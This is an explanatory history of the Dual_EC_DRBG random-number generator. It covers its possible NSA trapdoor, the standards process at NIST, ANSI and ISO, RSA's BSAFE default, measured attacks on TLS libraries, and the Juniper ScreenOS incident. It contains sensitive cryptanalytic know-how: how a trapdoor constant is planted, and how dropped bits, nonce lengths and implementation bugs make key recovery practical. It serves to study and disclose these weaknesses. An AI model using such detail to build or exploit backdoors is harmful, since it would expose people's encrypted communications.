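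A planted backdoor would break the proof at a different place. Brown and Gjøsteen write that the proof "makes essential use of Q being random", because otherwise the adversary may know d. In the Diffie–Hellman step, anyone who knows q can multiply s₁P by it and check whether the result is s₁Q, so the three points no longer look unrelated.

A dishonest designer could pick a secret multiplier e at random and publish Q = eP. Every point other than the point at infinity would then be equally likely, just as if they had picked Q honestly, so the argument about the points would still hold against everyone except the designer. Brown and Gjøsteen also prove, under a weaker form of the Diffie–Hellman assumption together with the x-logarithm assumption, that an outsider who sees one output point cannot compute the point behind the next state. The holder of d can compute it with one multiplication.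 The mathematics that would make an honest Dual_EC_DRBG safe would therefore also keep other people from using a planted trapdoor.

The paper went online six months before Shumow and Ferguson's talk but mentioned the danger only in passing. In *Opening Discussion*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gjøsteen (2013) conceded that he and Brown had merely stated that Q had to be random, and that Shumow and Ferguson were right to emphasize the point.

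### What tests of the output can find

NIST had published a suite of statistical tests for random-number generators in 2001. Suites like this look for general patterns, such as too many ones or overly long runs of the same bit. The Eindhoven distinguisher detected a more specific pattern by using the equation of the curve. A generator can therefore have a detectable bias that nobody finds until someone studies its design.

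No test of the output can show whether anybody knows d, because an honest and a dishonest designer can publish identical generators. Someone with unlimited computing power could calculate d from P and Q, but would still not learn whether the designer already knew it.

The bias and the trapdoor can occur separately. If implementers generate their own Q verifiably and keep the recommended output length, the bias remains but nobody is likely to know d. Mui and colleagues built a variant that removes the bias but keeps the trapdoor. It uses a second curve, the quadratic twist, chosen so that almost every number modulo p is an x-coordinate on exactly one of the two curves. At each step, one bit of the state determines which curve supplies the output, and another determines which supplies the next state.

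Their generator can output the whole x-coordinate because the two curves together cover the numbers almost evenly. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the output from random bits if the points on both curves are random and if the Diffie–Hellman problem and a less familiar problem about discrete logarithms are both hard. But a designer who knows the hidden links between the points can recover the state after two blocks on average. The attack takes less computation than the one on the original generator, since there are no missing bits to guess.

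### Dropping more bits

Releasing fewer bits would have weakened both the bias and the trapdoor. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko suggested that 176 bits per step would make their attack impractical. The table shows the effect of different choices on P-256. The advantages come from Brown and Gjøsteen's formula, 1/√(2π·2ᵏ) for k dropped bits. The number of trials needed to use d, about 2ᵏ⁻¹, comes from the estimate in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

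| Bits dropped | Bits released per step | Best advantage from one block | Trials for someone who knows d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 240 | 1 in 640 | 2¹⁵ |
| 32 | 224 | 1 in 160,000 | 2³¹ |
| 80 | 176 | 1 in 3 trillion | 2⁷⁹ |
| 128 | 128 | 1 in 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2¹²⁷ |

Dropping slightly more bits from each block would have hidden the bias while leaving the trapdoor usable. With 32 bits dropped, detecting the bias with confidence would take nearly two terabytes of output and about four billion checks for each block. Someone who knew d would need about two billion trials to recover a state. That is 65,536 times as much computation as before, but a well-funded agency could manage it. Dropping half the bits, as Shumow and Ferguson later proposed, defeats both attacks.

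Even with shorter output, the generator would have lacked a security proof based on a well-studied problem. Farashahi, Schoenmakers and Sidorenko (2006) showed in *Efficient Pseudorandom Generators Based on the DDH Assumption* that such a proof was possible for a modified design whose security relies only on the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. In 2013, Gjøsteen recommended that anyone who insisted on using the original drop more than 16 bits and replace the NSA's points with random ones.

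## The warnings and what the standards bodies did with them

Members of the committee that drafted the generator knew by 2005 that whoever chose Q might hold a trapdoor. NIST still published the standard with the NSA's Q in June 2006, and kept that Q in the standard after Shumow and Ferguson publicly described the attack in August 2007.

Most of the evidence about who knew what emerged only in 2014. That year Kelsey reconstructed the events for NIST's outside reviewers, and NIST released internal emails and drafts after two freedom-of-information requests, one from Representative Alan Grayson and Matthew Stoller and the other from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Bernstein and colleagues used both sets of material in their history. The record still has gaps, and Kelsey (2015) admits in *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* that NIST's staff often struggled to find old drafts, notes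 and minutes when reconstructing what had happened.

### ISO drops its own draft

By the summer of 2003, ISO was well into writing its own standard for random-number generators, and the draft did not include Dual_EC_DRBG. Of the 24 countries that voted on the draft, 19 approved it. Members sent more than 150 comments, most of them small corrections, such as changing "Any secure hash" to "Any secure hash function".

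Only the US delegation objected to the whole document. It argued that the draft lacked depth and that ISO should start again from ANSI's X9.82. It attached a 153-page version of X9.82 rewritten in ISO's format. The delegation acknowledged that ANSI had not approved X9.82 either and promised to pass on later changes. The attachment described Dual_EC_DRBG in full, including the points P and Q that NIST later standardized for each of the three curves. ISO accepted the proposal and published the result two years later.

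Bernstein and colleagues call this a "rather blunt takeover". The delegation had an ordinary argument for it, since X9.82 was longer and more detailed, and Dual_EC_DRBG was only one part of it. There is also no sign that anyone outside the NSA had noticed the trapdoor by then. But ISO's members could have kept the draft most of them had just approved. By replacing it, they made their standard depend on a text that came largely from NIST and the NSA.

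### The draft and workshop of 2004

NIST had its own reasons to want a new standard. Green notes in *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* that NIST had approved few generators until then, and that those had known design weaknesses. In July 2004, NIST held a public workshop on random-number generation. ANSI gave it special permission to post the June draft of X9.82 before the workshop, and NIST took the draft down afterwards.

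This was an early chance for outsiders to read the full algorithm, but they had little help in judging it. Several NSA employees participated actively in the workshop, but Johnson, of Entrust, presented Dual_EC_DRBG, and none of the workshop documents named its designer. The June draft also required products that needed FIPS validation to use the points supplied in the document, a rule that later became very important.

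### Kelsey asks where Q came from

On 27 October 2004, Kelsey sent Johnson an email with the subject "Minding our Ps and Qs in Dual_EC", in which he asked, "Do you know where Q comes from in Dual_EC_DRBG?"

Johnson replied 25 minutes later that P was G, the standard base point of the curve, and that Q was "(in essence) the public key for some random private key". He added that Q could also have been generated "like a(nother) canonical G", meaning by a procedure that would make it hard for anyone to know the private key, but "NSA kyboshed this idea, and I was not allowed to publicly discuss it". He mentioned this in case Kelsey was thinking of "going there".

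The private key in Johnson's reply is the number e for which Q = eP, and anyone who knows e can immediately compute d. His wording leaves some room for doubt, because such a number exists for every Q, whether or not anyone knows it, and "in essence" could mean only that. However, Johnson presented the canonical method as an alternative that the NSA had rejected, so the natural reading is that somebody picked a secret number and multiplied P by it.

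Kelsey forwarded the reply to a NIST colleague within half an hour. Kelsey wrote in 2014 that he "didn't catch why this was significant then". This is believable, because no one had yet published the attack on Dual_EC_DRBG and he was open about how little he knew of the mathematics. In a note on an internal draft of X9.82, Kelsey, who was NIST's editor, described the section on such generators as "the limit of my competence" and asked "Don or Dan or one of the NSA guys" to check it, though the NSA had supplied the generator.

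The reply should have worried even someone who couldn't follow the algebra. It showed that a public way of choosing Q existed, that the NSA had ruled it out, and that the agency didn't want people to discuss it. Bernstein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a legitimate reason for discouraging discussion. Kelsey could have asked the NSA what had happened to the private key, or proposed that NIST generate a new Q.

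### Certicom describes the trapdoor in a patent application

Less than three months later, on 21 January 2005, the Canadian company Certicom filed a provisional patent application that explained the attack. The two named inventors, Scott Vanstone and Daniel Brown, both took part in the ANSI discussions, and Brown later worked with Gjøsteen on the generator's security proof.

*Certicom's patent applications regarding Dual EC key escrow*, from Project Bullrun, quotes the main passages of the applications. Brown and Vanstone wrote that anyone who knew the number linking the two points could use one output to narrow the next state to between 2⁶ and 2¹⁹ possibilities, then use a further output to identify the right one. They warned that "standardizers or implementers" might know this number. They also pointed out that the unencrypted random values in a TLS handshake would supply the output the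 attack needs.

The application described both a use for the trapdoor and a way to remove it. The use was key escrow, in which a trusted party, such as a law enforcement agency, keeps the means to recover other people's keys. To remove the trapdoor, Brown and Vanstone proposed generating Q in a way that others could verify, which was essentially the method that the NSA had told Johnson not to discuss.

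The NSA received a copy of Certicom's patent application. The US patent office sends applications that may affect national security to defence agencies, which can ask it to keep them secret. The office referred Certicom's application to the Department of Defense in March or April 2005 (the records disagree on the date), and an NSA reviewer recommended against secrecy on 2 February 2006. The NSA therefore had an outsider's description of the trapdoor at least four months, and probably more than a year, before NIST published the standard. The recommendation form doesn't show whether the reviewer informed the NSA staff who had supplied the generator.

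Brown and Vanstone apparently never reported the attack to the ANSI group. In a January 2014 email, Brown said he had tried to make the possibility public "at first quietly", through the patent and a remark in his March 2006 paper. Once others had publicized it more widely, he expected ANSI's working group and NIST to withdraw the default points. Certicom also had a commercial interest, because a patent on the remedy is worth more if the standard needs that remedy.

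The World Intellectual Property Organization published the full application on 27 July 2006, a month after NIST published the standard. From then on, anyone could read a clear account of the trapdoor and how to exploit it. The application went generally unnoticed until December 2013, when Lange, Bernstein and Nadia Heninger presented it at a conference in Germany.

### Ferguson's report and the NSA's answer

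Ferguson told the ANSI group about the attack in 2005. Kelsey's slides of May 2014, which Bernstein and colleagues quote, also give the NSA's answer. The agency told the group that it had "generated (P,Q) in a secure, classified way". It wanted existing devices with these points to be able to pass FIPS validation, and thought it "would be reasonable to allow other users to generate their own (P,Q)".

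The first part of this answer didn't address Ferguson's concern, because a method can be secure against outsiders and still leave the NSA with the private key. In one of the individual expert reports that NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology published in 2014, Steven Lipner of Microsoft accepted that the statement might be literally true. But he saw no clear justification for the secrecy, because there were secure ways of generating the points that the NSA could have made public.

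The request about existing devices had more substance. The Department of Defense was already using the algorithm, and Kelsey recalls that at least one vendor had implemented it with the original points. If NIST had replaced Q outright, those products could not have passed validation. But Bart Preneel of KU Leuven, another of the experts, found the argument very weak. Different products' generators don't have to use the same points, so NIST could have added other points without affecting products that used the old ones.

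Kelsey explained the group's decision by saying that the trapdoor "didn't seem like a real threat". NIST's staff thought it unlikely that the NSA would have planted one. They later told the reviewers that they had asked themselves "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when they should have asked whether to standardize an algorithm that could have one. Ferguson's report was already enough to answer that second question, whereas the first depended on how far they trusted the NSA.

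The way such committees work also made it easy to leave the generator in. Edward Felten of Princeton, also one of the experts, observed that standards committees work by compromise and will often accept a proposal that one determined member supports if it "seems harmless". In his 2015 slides, Kelsey likewise listed Dual_EC_DRBG's champion on the editing committee among the causes of the failure.

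### An appendix that few could use

The group compromised by keeping the NSA's points and letting implementers generate their own. NIST put the procedure for generating new points in an appendix to SP 800-90, but advised readers to use the supplied ones "to avoid using potentially weak points". This suggested that the risk lay in choosing new points, although the committee had added the appendix because of doubts about the existing ones. NIST did not explain where P and Q came from or what their designer might be able to do with them.

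The validation rule was a more serious obstacle. Project Bullrun quotes the sentence in the standard that required any product seeking a FIPS 140-2 certificate to use the supplied points. Laboratories tested cryptographic products against FIPS 140-2, and their instructions covered only the supplied points. A company that replaced Q to protect its customers would therefore have lost the certificate it needed to sell to many federal agencies.

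This rule may have been an oversight. It was already in the June 2004 draft, before Ferguson's report, and nobody changed it when the appendix was added. It was also stricter than what the NSA had asked for in its answer. Richard George, who was technical director of the agency's Information Assurance Directorate at the time, said in a 2014 talk that he had told the drafters "you can let anybody else put any parameters in that they want". Bernstein and colleagues know of no public comment from the NSA on why the validation rule prevented this.

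The rule left the appendix with almost no practical effect. Kelsey wrote in 2013 that, as far as NIST knew, nobody had ever used the procedure. NIST also told Preneel that it didn't know of anyone who had asked to validate other points, although such a request would have gone to a laboratory, which might not have told NIST.

NIST had several better options. Bernstein and colleagues suggest recommending a new, publicly generated Q while still permitting the NSA's. Felten adds that NIST could have chosen the new points at a public ceremony, supplied no points, or had the generator pass its output through a one-way function before releasing it, so that nobody could work back from the output to a point on the curve. The table compares these options with what NIST did.

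| Option | Possible trapdoor | Products already using the NSA's points |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend a new public Q, permit the old one | Removed from products that adopt the new Q | Could still pass validation |
| Supply no points, only the procedure | Removed wherever implementers follow the procedure | Would have to change |
| Put the output through a one-way function | Removed for any choice of points | Would have to change |
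| Drop the generator | Removed | Would need another generator |
| Keep the NSA's points and add the appendix | Remains in every validated version of the generator | Could still pass validation |

The first option would have given the NSA everything it had asked for in 2005. It would have taken NIST very little effort, since a computer can generate a point by hashing in a fraction of a second.

### Late comments on the bias

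NIST published its draft of SP 800-90 on 16 December 2005 and asked for comments by 1 February 2006, which gave outsiders six and a half weeks, including the winter holidays. Gjøsteen's paper on the bias arrived in March, and the Eindhoven paper appeared in May. NIST included neither when it posted the public comments on the draft online in April 2014.

Both papers missed the deadline, but NIST was not strict about it. Documents obtained by the journalist Jeff Larson show that NIST acted on comments from Matthew Campagna of Pitney Bowes on 3 February and from Johnson on 31 March, after Gjøsteen had written. The released files show that NIST was still editing the text in May, so it had time to deal with the bias.

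NIST knew about the problem and chose to accept it. According to Felten, the NSA asserted that the generator didn't need the obvious fix, discarding more bits, and NIST took its word. Discarding enough bits would also have disabled the trapdoor, though nobody had yet explained this in public. The published standard mentioned only an optional workaround for the bias. Kelsey conceded in his 2015 slides that the bias violated NIST's own requirements for such generators.

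Readers of the finished standard could not easily tell how much of it came from the NSA. The title page named two NIST authors, Barker and Kelsey, and the co-authors from the NSA appeared only in the acknowledgements. NIST later told its reviewers that it did not always name individual contributors because the NSA had to clear their names before publication, which took time. Readers therefore had no official statement of who had chosen the unexplained constants.

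### What Shumow and Ferguson alleged

ANSI's committee approved its own version of the standard in 2007. On 21 August that year, Shumow and Ferguson presented the trapdoor at Crypto, an annual cryptography conference in Santa Barbara. They spoke at the rump session, an evening of short, informal talks on recent results.

Their claims were narrower than many later accounts suggest. They presented the attack but had made it work only with their own points. They said that the generator's security depended on a single discrete logarithm problem, and that they didn't know whether its designer had been aware of this. They wrote on one slide that they were not accusing NIST of deliberately putting in a back door. They had no evidence that anyone knew d for the standard's own points, and their title referred only to the "possibility" of a back door.

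Ferguson had told the ANSI group much the same two years earlier. But the 2007 audience was several hundred cryptographers who had no part in the standard and no reason to keep the discussion within a committee. According to Preneel, the talk led ANSI's working group and NIST to discuss the matter again, and both decided to leave their standards unchanged.

### Schneier's article and NIST's reply

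The warning reached a wider public on 15 November 2007, when *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* (Schneier, 2007) explained the talk to readers of *Wired* magazine. Schneier was a well-known cryptographer who had designed an earlier random-number generator, Yarrow, with Kelsey and Ferguson.

He went further than Shumow and Ferguson by naming a suspect. He wrote that Dual_EC_DRBG was in the standard only because the NSA had championed it, and that its weakness "can only be described as a backdoor". But he didn't claim to know who had the secret numbers. He wrote that the NSA might have them, or one of its employees acting alone, or someone at NIST or in the ANSI group. "Maybe nobody does," he added, but NIST had no way to prove that.

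Schneier also argued that relying on that one discrete logarithm problem made the design fragile even if no one had planted a backdoor. He guessed that most companies wouldn't bother to generate their own points, and Kelsey's later account supports this. He advised against using the generator "under any circumstances".

Even so, he admitted he couldn't see what the NSA was trying to do. The trapdoor was public and "rather obvious", which made it a strange choice for a spy agency. The generator was too slow for anyone to want, and it was easy to replace with another, so nobody needed to keep it for compatibility. He was puzzled because he assumed nobody would use a generator with such a reputation. He didn't know that a major security company had already made it the default in its products.

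Barker replied to Schneier for NIST on 28 November. She wrote that NIST was not withdrawing the algorithm "at this time" because it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers. Felten quotes a slightly different version from the released files, but the reasoning is the same.

This was a poor reason to keep the generator. NIST was in effect asking critics for proof that, as they had just explained, no outsider could get by examining the constants. Only the designer could have supplied it, through a confession or a leak.

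NIST also knew more than it disclosed in the letter. It had Johnson's email, which described Q as a public key and reported that the NSA had blocked a public alternative. Through the ANSI group, it had the NSA's statement that the agency had generated the points by a classified method. None of this proved that the NSA had kept the private key, so Barker's sentence may have been accurate. But disclosing it would have told Schneier who had chosen the constants, one of the things he said nobody knew. Preneel calls the letter evasive. He thinks NIST should have investigated who generated P and Q and published the answer. He expects that many people would then have demanded that NIST withdraw the standard.

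### Whether open scrutiny worked

On one reading, open scrutiny worked. Brown and Vanstone had found the trapdoor by January 2005, and Ferguson reported it the same year. Gjøsteen found the bias within three months of the first public NIST draft. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the public cryptographic community considered the generator "dead and gone" by the end of 2007. Anyone who followed the research had good reason to avoid it six years before the Snowden disclosures.

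However, the scrutiny that found the trapdoor was less open than this suggests. Brown, Vanstone and Ferguson all learned of it through ANSI's drafting process, whose documents outsiders could rarely see. Two years passed between Ferguson's report to the committee and his talk at Crypto, and NIST published the standard in between. Certicom's patent application was public for most of the second year, but this did little good because nobody was reading it. The public process added the talk and the article, which spread a warning the committee had already heard.

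The record better supports the other reading, that scrutiny failed because no finding obliged anyone to act. Each body could discuss an objection and carry on without having to publish a reason. Kelsey acknowledges that the editing committee ignored or played down outside feedback, and that NIST's writers handled comments however they preferred. Three organizations approved the generator, but none assessed it independently. ISO had taken its text from the ANSI draft, and Felten thinks that NIST took too much of that draft for granted when it wrote its own version.

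The law required NIST to consult the NSA but not to obey it, and NIST had turned the agency down before. Preneel gives the example of RMAC, a message authentication method that the NSA had recommended and that NIST withdrew after criticism. Outside critics could therefore succeed without any formal power. They failed with Dual_EC_DRBG partly because NIST lacked the expertise to judge the dispute itself, and partly because they could show only that a trapdoor was possible.

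In 2014 Lipner recommended that NIST's standards contain no constants whose origin NIST cannot explain. Such a rule requires whoever supplies the constants to explain them, and applying it takes no knowledge of elliptic curves. If NIST had followed it in October 2004, Johnson's reply would have been enough to exclude the NSA's Q unless the NSA agreed to explain how it had chosen Q.

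## Products that used the generator, and attacks on them

Someone who knew d could attack only some of the products that contained Dual_EC_DRBG. For the attack to work, the product has to run the generator with points whose d the attacker knows, send most of an output block unencrypted, and then draw a secret from the same generator. If the product mixes in additional input, the attacker must be able to guess that too. Whether a product met these conditions often depended on programming choices that had no obvious connection with randomness.

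### Many libraries, one default

NIST keeps a public list of the generators that laboratories have validated. In 2013 the list showed Dual_EC_DRBG in dozens of commercial software libraries. Bernstein and colleagues call this the biggest surprise of that autumn, because cryptographers had thought the algorithm dead for six years.

An entry on the list shows only that a library could run the generator, and not whether anyone used it. Many companies had an ordinary reason to include it. It often came in a package with the standard's three other generators, and companies chose which to offer their customers, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). Microsoft and Cisco made other generators their default, and Cisco said that none of its products used Dual_EC_DRBG. The open-source library OpenSSL added it because a sponsor asked for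 it. Steve Marquess, who managed the project, wrote in 2013, "I didn't think anyone would be stupid enough to actually use it".

BSAFE was the important exception. RSA Security, one of the best-known companies in the field, licensed this library to other technology companies, and programmers who kept its default settings got Dual_EC_DRBG.

### The $10 million contract and RSA's denial

In December 2013, Menn (2013) reported for Reuters in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. Two sources familiar with the contract said that it made the NSA's generator the default in BSAFE (quoted in Gruber, 2013). The sum was more than a third of the relevant RSA division's revenue for the previous year.

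Two days after the story appeared, RSA (2013) described the allegation as one of a "secret contract" to put "a known flawed random number generator" into BSAFE, and categorically denied it. RSA added that it had never entered into any contract "with the intention of weakening RSA's products" or introducing backdoors (quoted in ASIS International, *RSA Executive Chairman Addresses NSA Allegations at Cyber Conference*, 2014).

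RSA denied knowledge and intent, but EFF, the digital-rights group, pointed out that the company had not denied the core of the story, that it took the NSA's money and made the generator its default. Both accounts could be true. RSA dated its decision to 2004, before anyone had published the bias or the trapdoor, so it could have accepted the contract without knowing of any flaw. But that was also two years before NIST published the standard, so RSA made the generator its default before any standards body had approved it.

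RSA's later conduct is harder to explain. It kept the generator as the default after Shumow and Ferguson's talk in 2007, and advised customers to stop using it only in September 2013. At the company's conference in February 2014, Art Coviello, RSA's executive chairman, said that its remaining market for encryption tools was increasingly the federal government and its suppliers, and that using the algorithm as a default let RSA meet government certification requirements. That is a reason to offer an approved generator, but it does not explain why RSA chose this one, because from 2006 the standard contained three others that were much faster and could also pass validation. Coviello also said that RSA's work with the NSA had been on the public record for nearly a decade.

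The evidence for the payment itself still comes from Menn's two unnamed sources. As of 2015, Bernstein and colleagues knew of no public comment from the NSA about the payment, and RSA did not answer Bloomberg's questions in 2021.

### Attacks on four TLS libraries

*On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2014) measured how much computation the attack would take against four TLS implementations: two versions of BSAFE (one for C and C++, the other for Java), Microsoft's SChannel (which handles TLS in Windows), and the version of OpenSSL that had passed FIPS validation.

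Like Shumow and Ferguson, the researchers did not know d for the NSA's points, so they replaced Q in each library with a point whose d they knew. This took a lot of work for the three commercial libraries, which came without source code. For example, BSAFE-C stored tables of precomputed multiples of both points, and BSAFE-Java checked a digital signature on its own code. The researchers then recorded TLS connections as an eavesdropper would and recovered the keys. Anyone who knew d for the NSA's points could have attacked BSAFE and SChannel without changing them.

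The computation an attack required depended mainly on how many consecutive bytes of output each handshake revealed. In the TLS versions then in use, four of the 32 bytes in the server's random value held the current time, which left 28 bytes from the generator, two fewer than a full block of 30. An attacker who sees 28 bytes must guess four bytes of the x-coordinate instead of two, which takes up to about 2³¹ multiplications by d instead of 2¹⁵. The table gives the worst-case times on a cluster of 16 processors.

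| Library and situation | Output the attacker uses | What the attacker must guess | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE-C | 60 bytes: session identifier and server's random value | Two bytes, and where the block begins | 0.04 |
| BSAFE-Java | 28 bytes: server's random value | Four bytes | 64 |
| SChannel, with earlier handshakes | 28 bytes: server's random value | Four bytes | 63 |
| SChannel, one handshake | Session identifier, partly altered | Two bytes, and the altered part | 183 |
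| Repaired OpenSSL, process number and counter known | 32 bytes: session identifier | Two bytes, and the time to the microsecond | 0.02 |
| Repaired OpenSSL, only counter known | 32 bytes: session identifier | The same, and the process number | 83 |

BSAFE-C was easy to attack because, to save computation, it kept leftover bytes for the next request instead of discarding them. The session identifier and the random value therefore formed one unbroken run of output. The attacker doesn't know where in this run a block begins, but has only 30 positions to try. The attack took about 16 seconds on average on a single four-core processor.

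BSAFE-Java discarded unused generator output. Its session identifier didn't help an attacker recover more output either, because it repeated 20 bytes of the random value and filled the rest with fixed text naming the RSA product. But that text let an eavesdropper identify which servers were running the library.

SChannel generated the server's secret before the random value in the greeting, which hindered the attack because it can only predict later outputs. An eavesdropper could instead start from the random value of an earlier handshake. With only one handshake, they had to use the session identifier, which SChannel generated before the secret. SChannel replaced the first four bytes of that identifier with their remainder on division by 20,000, leaving over 200,000 possibilities for the original bytes. An attacker who recovered the secret could read more than one connection, because SChannel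 reused it for two hours.

OpenSSL revealed a complete block and two bytes of the next, which is almost ideal for the attacker. However, it was the only one of the four to supply additional input with each request: the time in seconds and microseconds, a counter and the process number assigned by the operating system. The handshake revealed the seconds. An attacker who knew the counter and process number from an earlier attack had to try only about a million microsecond values. Otherwise, each unknown bit of the counter doubled the attack time from the 83 minutes in the table.

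OpenSSL's users were safer than these times suggest, because a faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. The library skipped this self-test in the mode that testers used, so it passed validation even though the generator could not produce numbers for customers. Checkoway and colleagues had to fix the bug before they could attack the library. They infer that perhaps nobody had ever used Dual_EC_DRBG with OpenSSL, although a company that built its own product on the library could have fixed the bug without announcing it.

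None of the attacks in the experiments needed the extra update step that NIST added in March 2007. The step helps an attacker when a product supplies additional input, but BSAFE and SChannel supplied none. OpenSSL did supply some, but it requested 32 bytes for the session identifier, which takes two blocks, and the ordinary update between those blocks was enough for the attack. If OpenSSL had requested 30 bytes or fewer, the attack would have depended on the new step.

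### How far an attacker could go

All these attacks work on recorded connections, even years later. They can also expose a server's permanent signing key. Some servers prove their identity with DSA or ECDSA signatures, each of which requires a fresh secret number. An attacker who predicts one such number can calculate the key and impersonate the server from then on.

Checkoway and colleagues estimated that the electricity for a typical attack would cost between a thousandth of a cent and one dollar. With about 100,000 processors, a number the largest supercomputers of the time approached, an attacker could break a BSAFE or SChannel connection in under a second. That speed would matter to an agency that wanted to read many connections, because an hour per connection, though trivial for one target, is prohibitive for millions.

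The number of exposed servers is much less clear. Checkoway and colleagues contacted web servers across the internet and received 21.8 million replies. Only 720 contained the BSAFE-Java text. Another 2.7 million showed the pattern that SChannel's division by 20,000 leaves in the session identifier, but SChannel used a different generator by default. BSAFE-C normally left no such mark, so the survey could not count servers that used it. The survey also covered only servers that answered on the standard HTTPS port.

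Richard George, the former NSA technical director, dismissed the criticism in a May 2014 talk that Bernstein and colleagues quote. He said he had challenged critics to generate their own parameters and recover the numbers "in real life", and that "no one has done it yet." Checkoway and colleagues had published an experiment that did this the month before.

### Extended Random

A change to TLS could remove the obstacle of the 28-byte limit. In 2008 Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, and Margaret Salter of the NSA proposed to the IETF an extension called Extended Random. A client that supports it sends a longer random value in its greeting, and the server replies with one of the same length. The extra output supplies the two missing bytes of the block and part of the next block for checking guesses. According to Bernstein and colleagues, this cuts the attack from about 2³¹ trials to 2¹⁵.

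Extended Random helps an attacker more on the larger curves. On P-384, an ordinary greeting leaves 160 bits of the x-coordinate unknown, too many to guess even for someone who knows d. A long enough Extended Random value would reveal a whole block of output and make the P-384 version of the generator exploitable too.

The US Department of Defense, which funded the work, had asked for the extension. It said each side's public random value should be at least twice as long as the security level, for what the draft called "cryptographic parity". By this rule, a system designed to withstand an attack of 2¹²⁸ steps needs 256 random bits from each side, and TLS provided 224. Bernstein and colleagues see no merit in this argument. The random value only has to avoid repeating, and a server that generated 10¹⁸ values of 224 bits would have less than one chance in 10³¹ of repeating one.

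The extension is harmless but pointless with a sound generator, so it is weak evidence of anyone's purpose. Its effect on Dual_EC_DRBG is undisputed. Three similar proposals appeared between 2006 and 2010, and the IETF standardized neither those nor the extension.

RSA implemented Extended Random. Checkoway and colleagues found the code in BSAFE-Java, disabled by a single constant, and found signs in BSAFE-C that RSA had compiled the copy they examined without it. When they changed the constant, the Java server sent its ordinary random value and the extended one as a continuous stretch of output. As of April 2014, they had no evidence that RSA had shipped a version with the extension enabled, and none of their measured attacks relied on it. However, an earlier survey of internet traffic showed that someone was using the extension, as clients requested it in about one of every 77,000 connections.

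### Juniper's firewalls

The TLS experiments show what someone who knew d could have done. The case of Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, is the best evidence that somebody tried to exploit the generator in practice.

Juniper's NetScreen devices combined a firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between, say, two offices of a company. Banks, telecommunications companies and the US Department of Defense bought the devices. In October 2008 Juniper added Dual_EC_DRBG to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system.

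Five years later, after the Snowden disclosures, Juniper told customers not to worry, for two reasons. ScreenOS used a Q that Juniper had generated itself instead of the NSA's. It also never released Dual_EC's output directly, but fed it into X9.31, an older generator built on a block cipher. The second safeguard would have been enough by itself, because the output of X9.31 gives an attacker no x-coordinate to start from.

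On 17 December 2015 Juniper announced that a code review had found "unauthorized code" in ScreenOS that could let an attacker take control of the devices and decrypt VPN traffic. It gave few details, and researchers began comparing the repaired software with the versions it replaced. They traced the first problem to a hidden master password. The second arose because somebody had replaced Juniper's Q with another. The only differences in the code behind it were the x-coordinate of Q and the expected outputs of the generator's self-test.

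The new Q alone should not have helped the intruder, because X9.31 should have hidden Dual_EC_DRBG's raw output. Willem Pinckaers found the explanation within days. Cryptography Engineering's *On Juniper Backdoor* (2015) reported that a bug in ScreenOS let the raw output escape, both before and after the intruder's change.

### Why X9.31 never ran

Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, reconstructed the program in 2016 from the software that Juniper distributed. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) revised the account in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*

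When a program requested random numbers from ScreenOS, the main routine set a counter to 0 and called a second routine to give X9.31 a new seed and key. The second routine wrote 32 bytes of Dual_EC_DRBG output into a storage area, copied them into X9.31, and left the counter at 32. A loop in the main routine should then have overwritten the storage area with X9.31 output, eight bytes at a time, for as long as the counter was below 32. Because both routines used the same counter, the loop never ran, and the program received the 32 bytes of Dual_EC_DRBG output still in the storage area.

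The fault is easy to miss. According to Checkoway and colleagues, several experienced researchers suspected a bug in the routine and read it, but did not see this one. The laboratory that evaluated ScreenOS for FIPS validation also missed it. It certified the product based on the X9.31 generator, which never ran. Juniper had not sought validation for Dual_EC_DRBG, so the rule about using the NSA's points did not prevent it from choosing its own.

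The bug was one of several changes between ScreenOS 6.1 and 6.2 that together made the VPN readable to anyone with the right d.

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 | What the change did for an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | X9.31 | Dual_EC_DRBG feeding X9.31 | Introduced the possible trapdoor |
| New seed for X9.31 | Every 10,000 requests | Every request | Made the bug affect all output |
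| Counter | Separate | Shared | Stopped X9.31 from running |
| Length of nonce | 20 bytes | 32 bytes | Left two bytes to guess instead of 12 |
| Nonces prepared in advance | No | Yes | Usually made one recorded connection enough |

Two VPN devices exchange these nonces unencrypted when they set up a connection. Checkoway and colleagues estimate that the attack needs at least 26 bytes of a block, so the 20-byte nonces of version 6.1 would have prevented it even with the bug. They know of no cryptographic advantage in nonces longer than 20 bytes.

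ScreenOS prepared nonces and secrets in advance, and it filled its stock of nonces first. This helped the attacker because the nonce for a connection usually came earlier in the generator's output than the secret for the same connection. Without the stock of nonces, an eavesdropper would have had to watch one connection to read the next.

As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers made all of these changes. Some have ordinary explanations. In the researchers' test, Dual_EC_DRBG took about 125 times as long as X9.31, and preparing numbers in advance is a natural way to hide such a delay. The shared counter could be the result of carelessness. Still, the attack required each of the first four changes, and all of them arrived in a single release.

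To confirm the analysis, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed a Q whose d they knew, and set up three kinds of VPN connection. They decrypted each connection from its own recorded traffic. Some configurations would have resisted the attack: if two devices used the older version of the key-exchange protocol and authenticated each other with a shared password, the attacker would also have had to guess the password.

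### The intruder's Q

The altered Q first appeared in ScreenOS releases of August and September 2012, and Juniper distributed it until December 2015. In October 2013, the company reassured customers that ScreenOS used its own points, not knowing that it was shipping the intruder's Q.

Someone who knew neither d could not have detected the switch from the devices' output. A separate programming error made ScreenOS recognizable from outside, because the first and thirty-first bytes of its nonces were never zero. In a random nonce, each of those bytes would be zero once in 256 times on average. An observer could identify the generator with fair confidence after several hundred nonces, but could not tell whose Q it was using.

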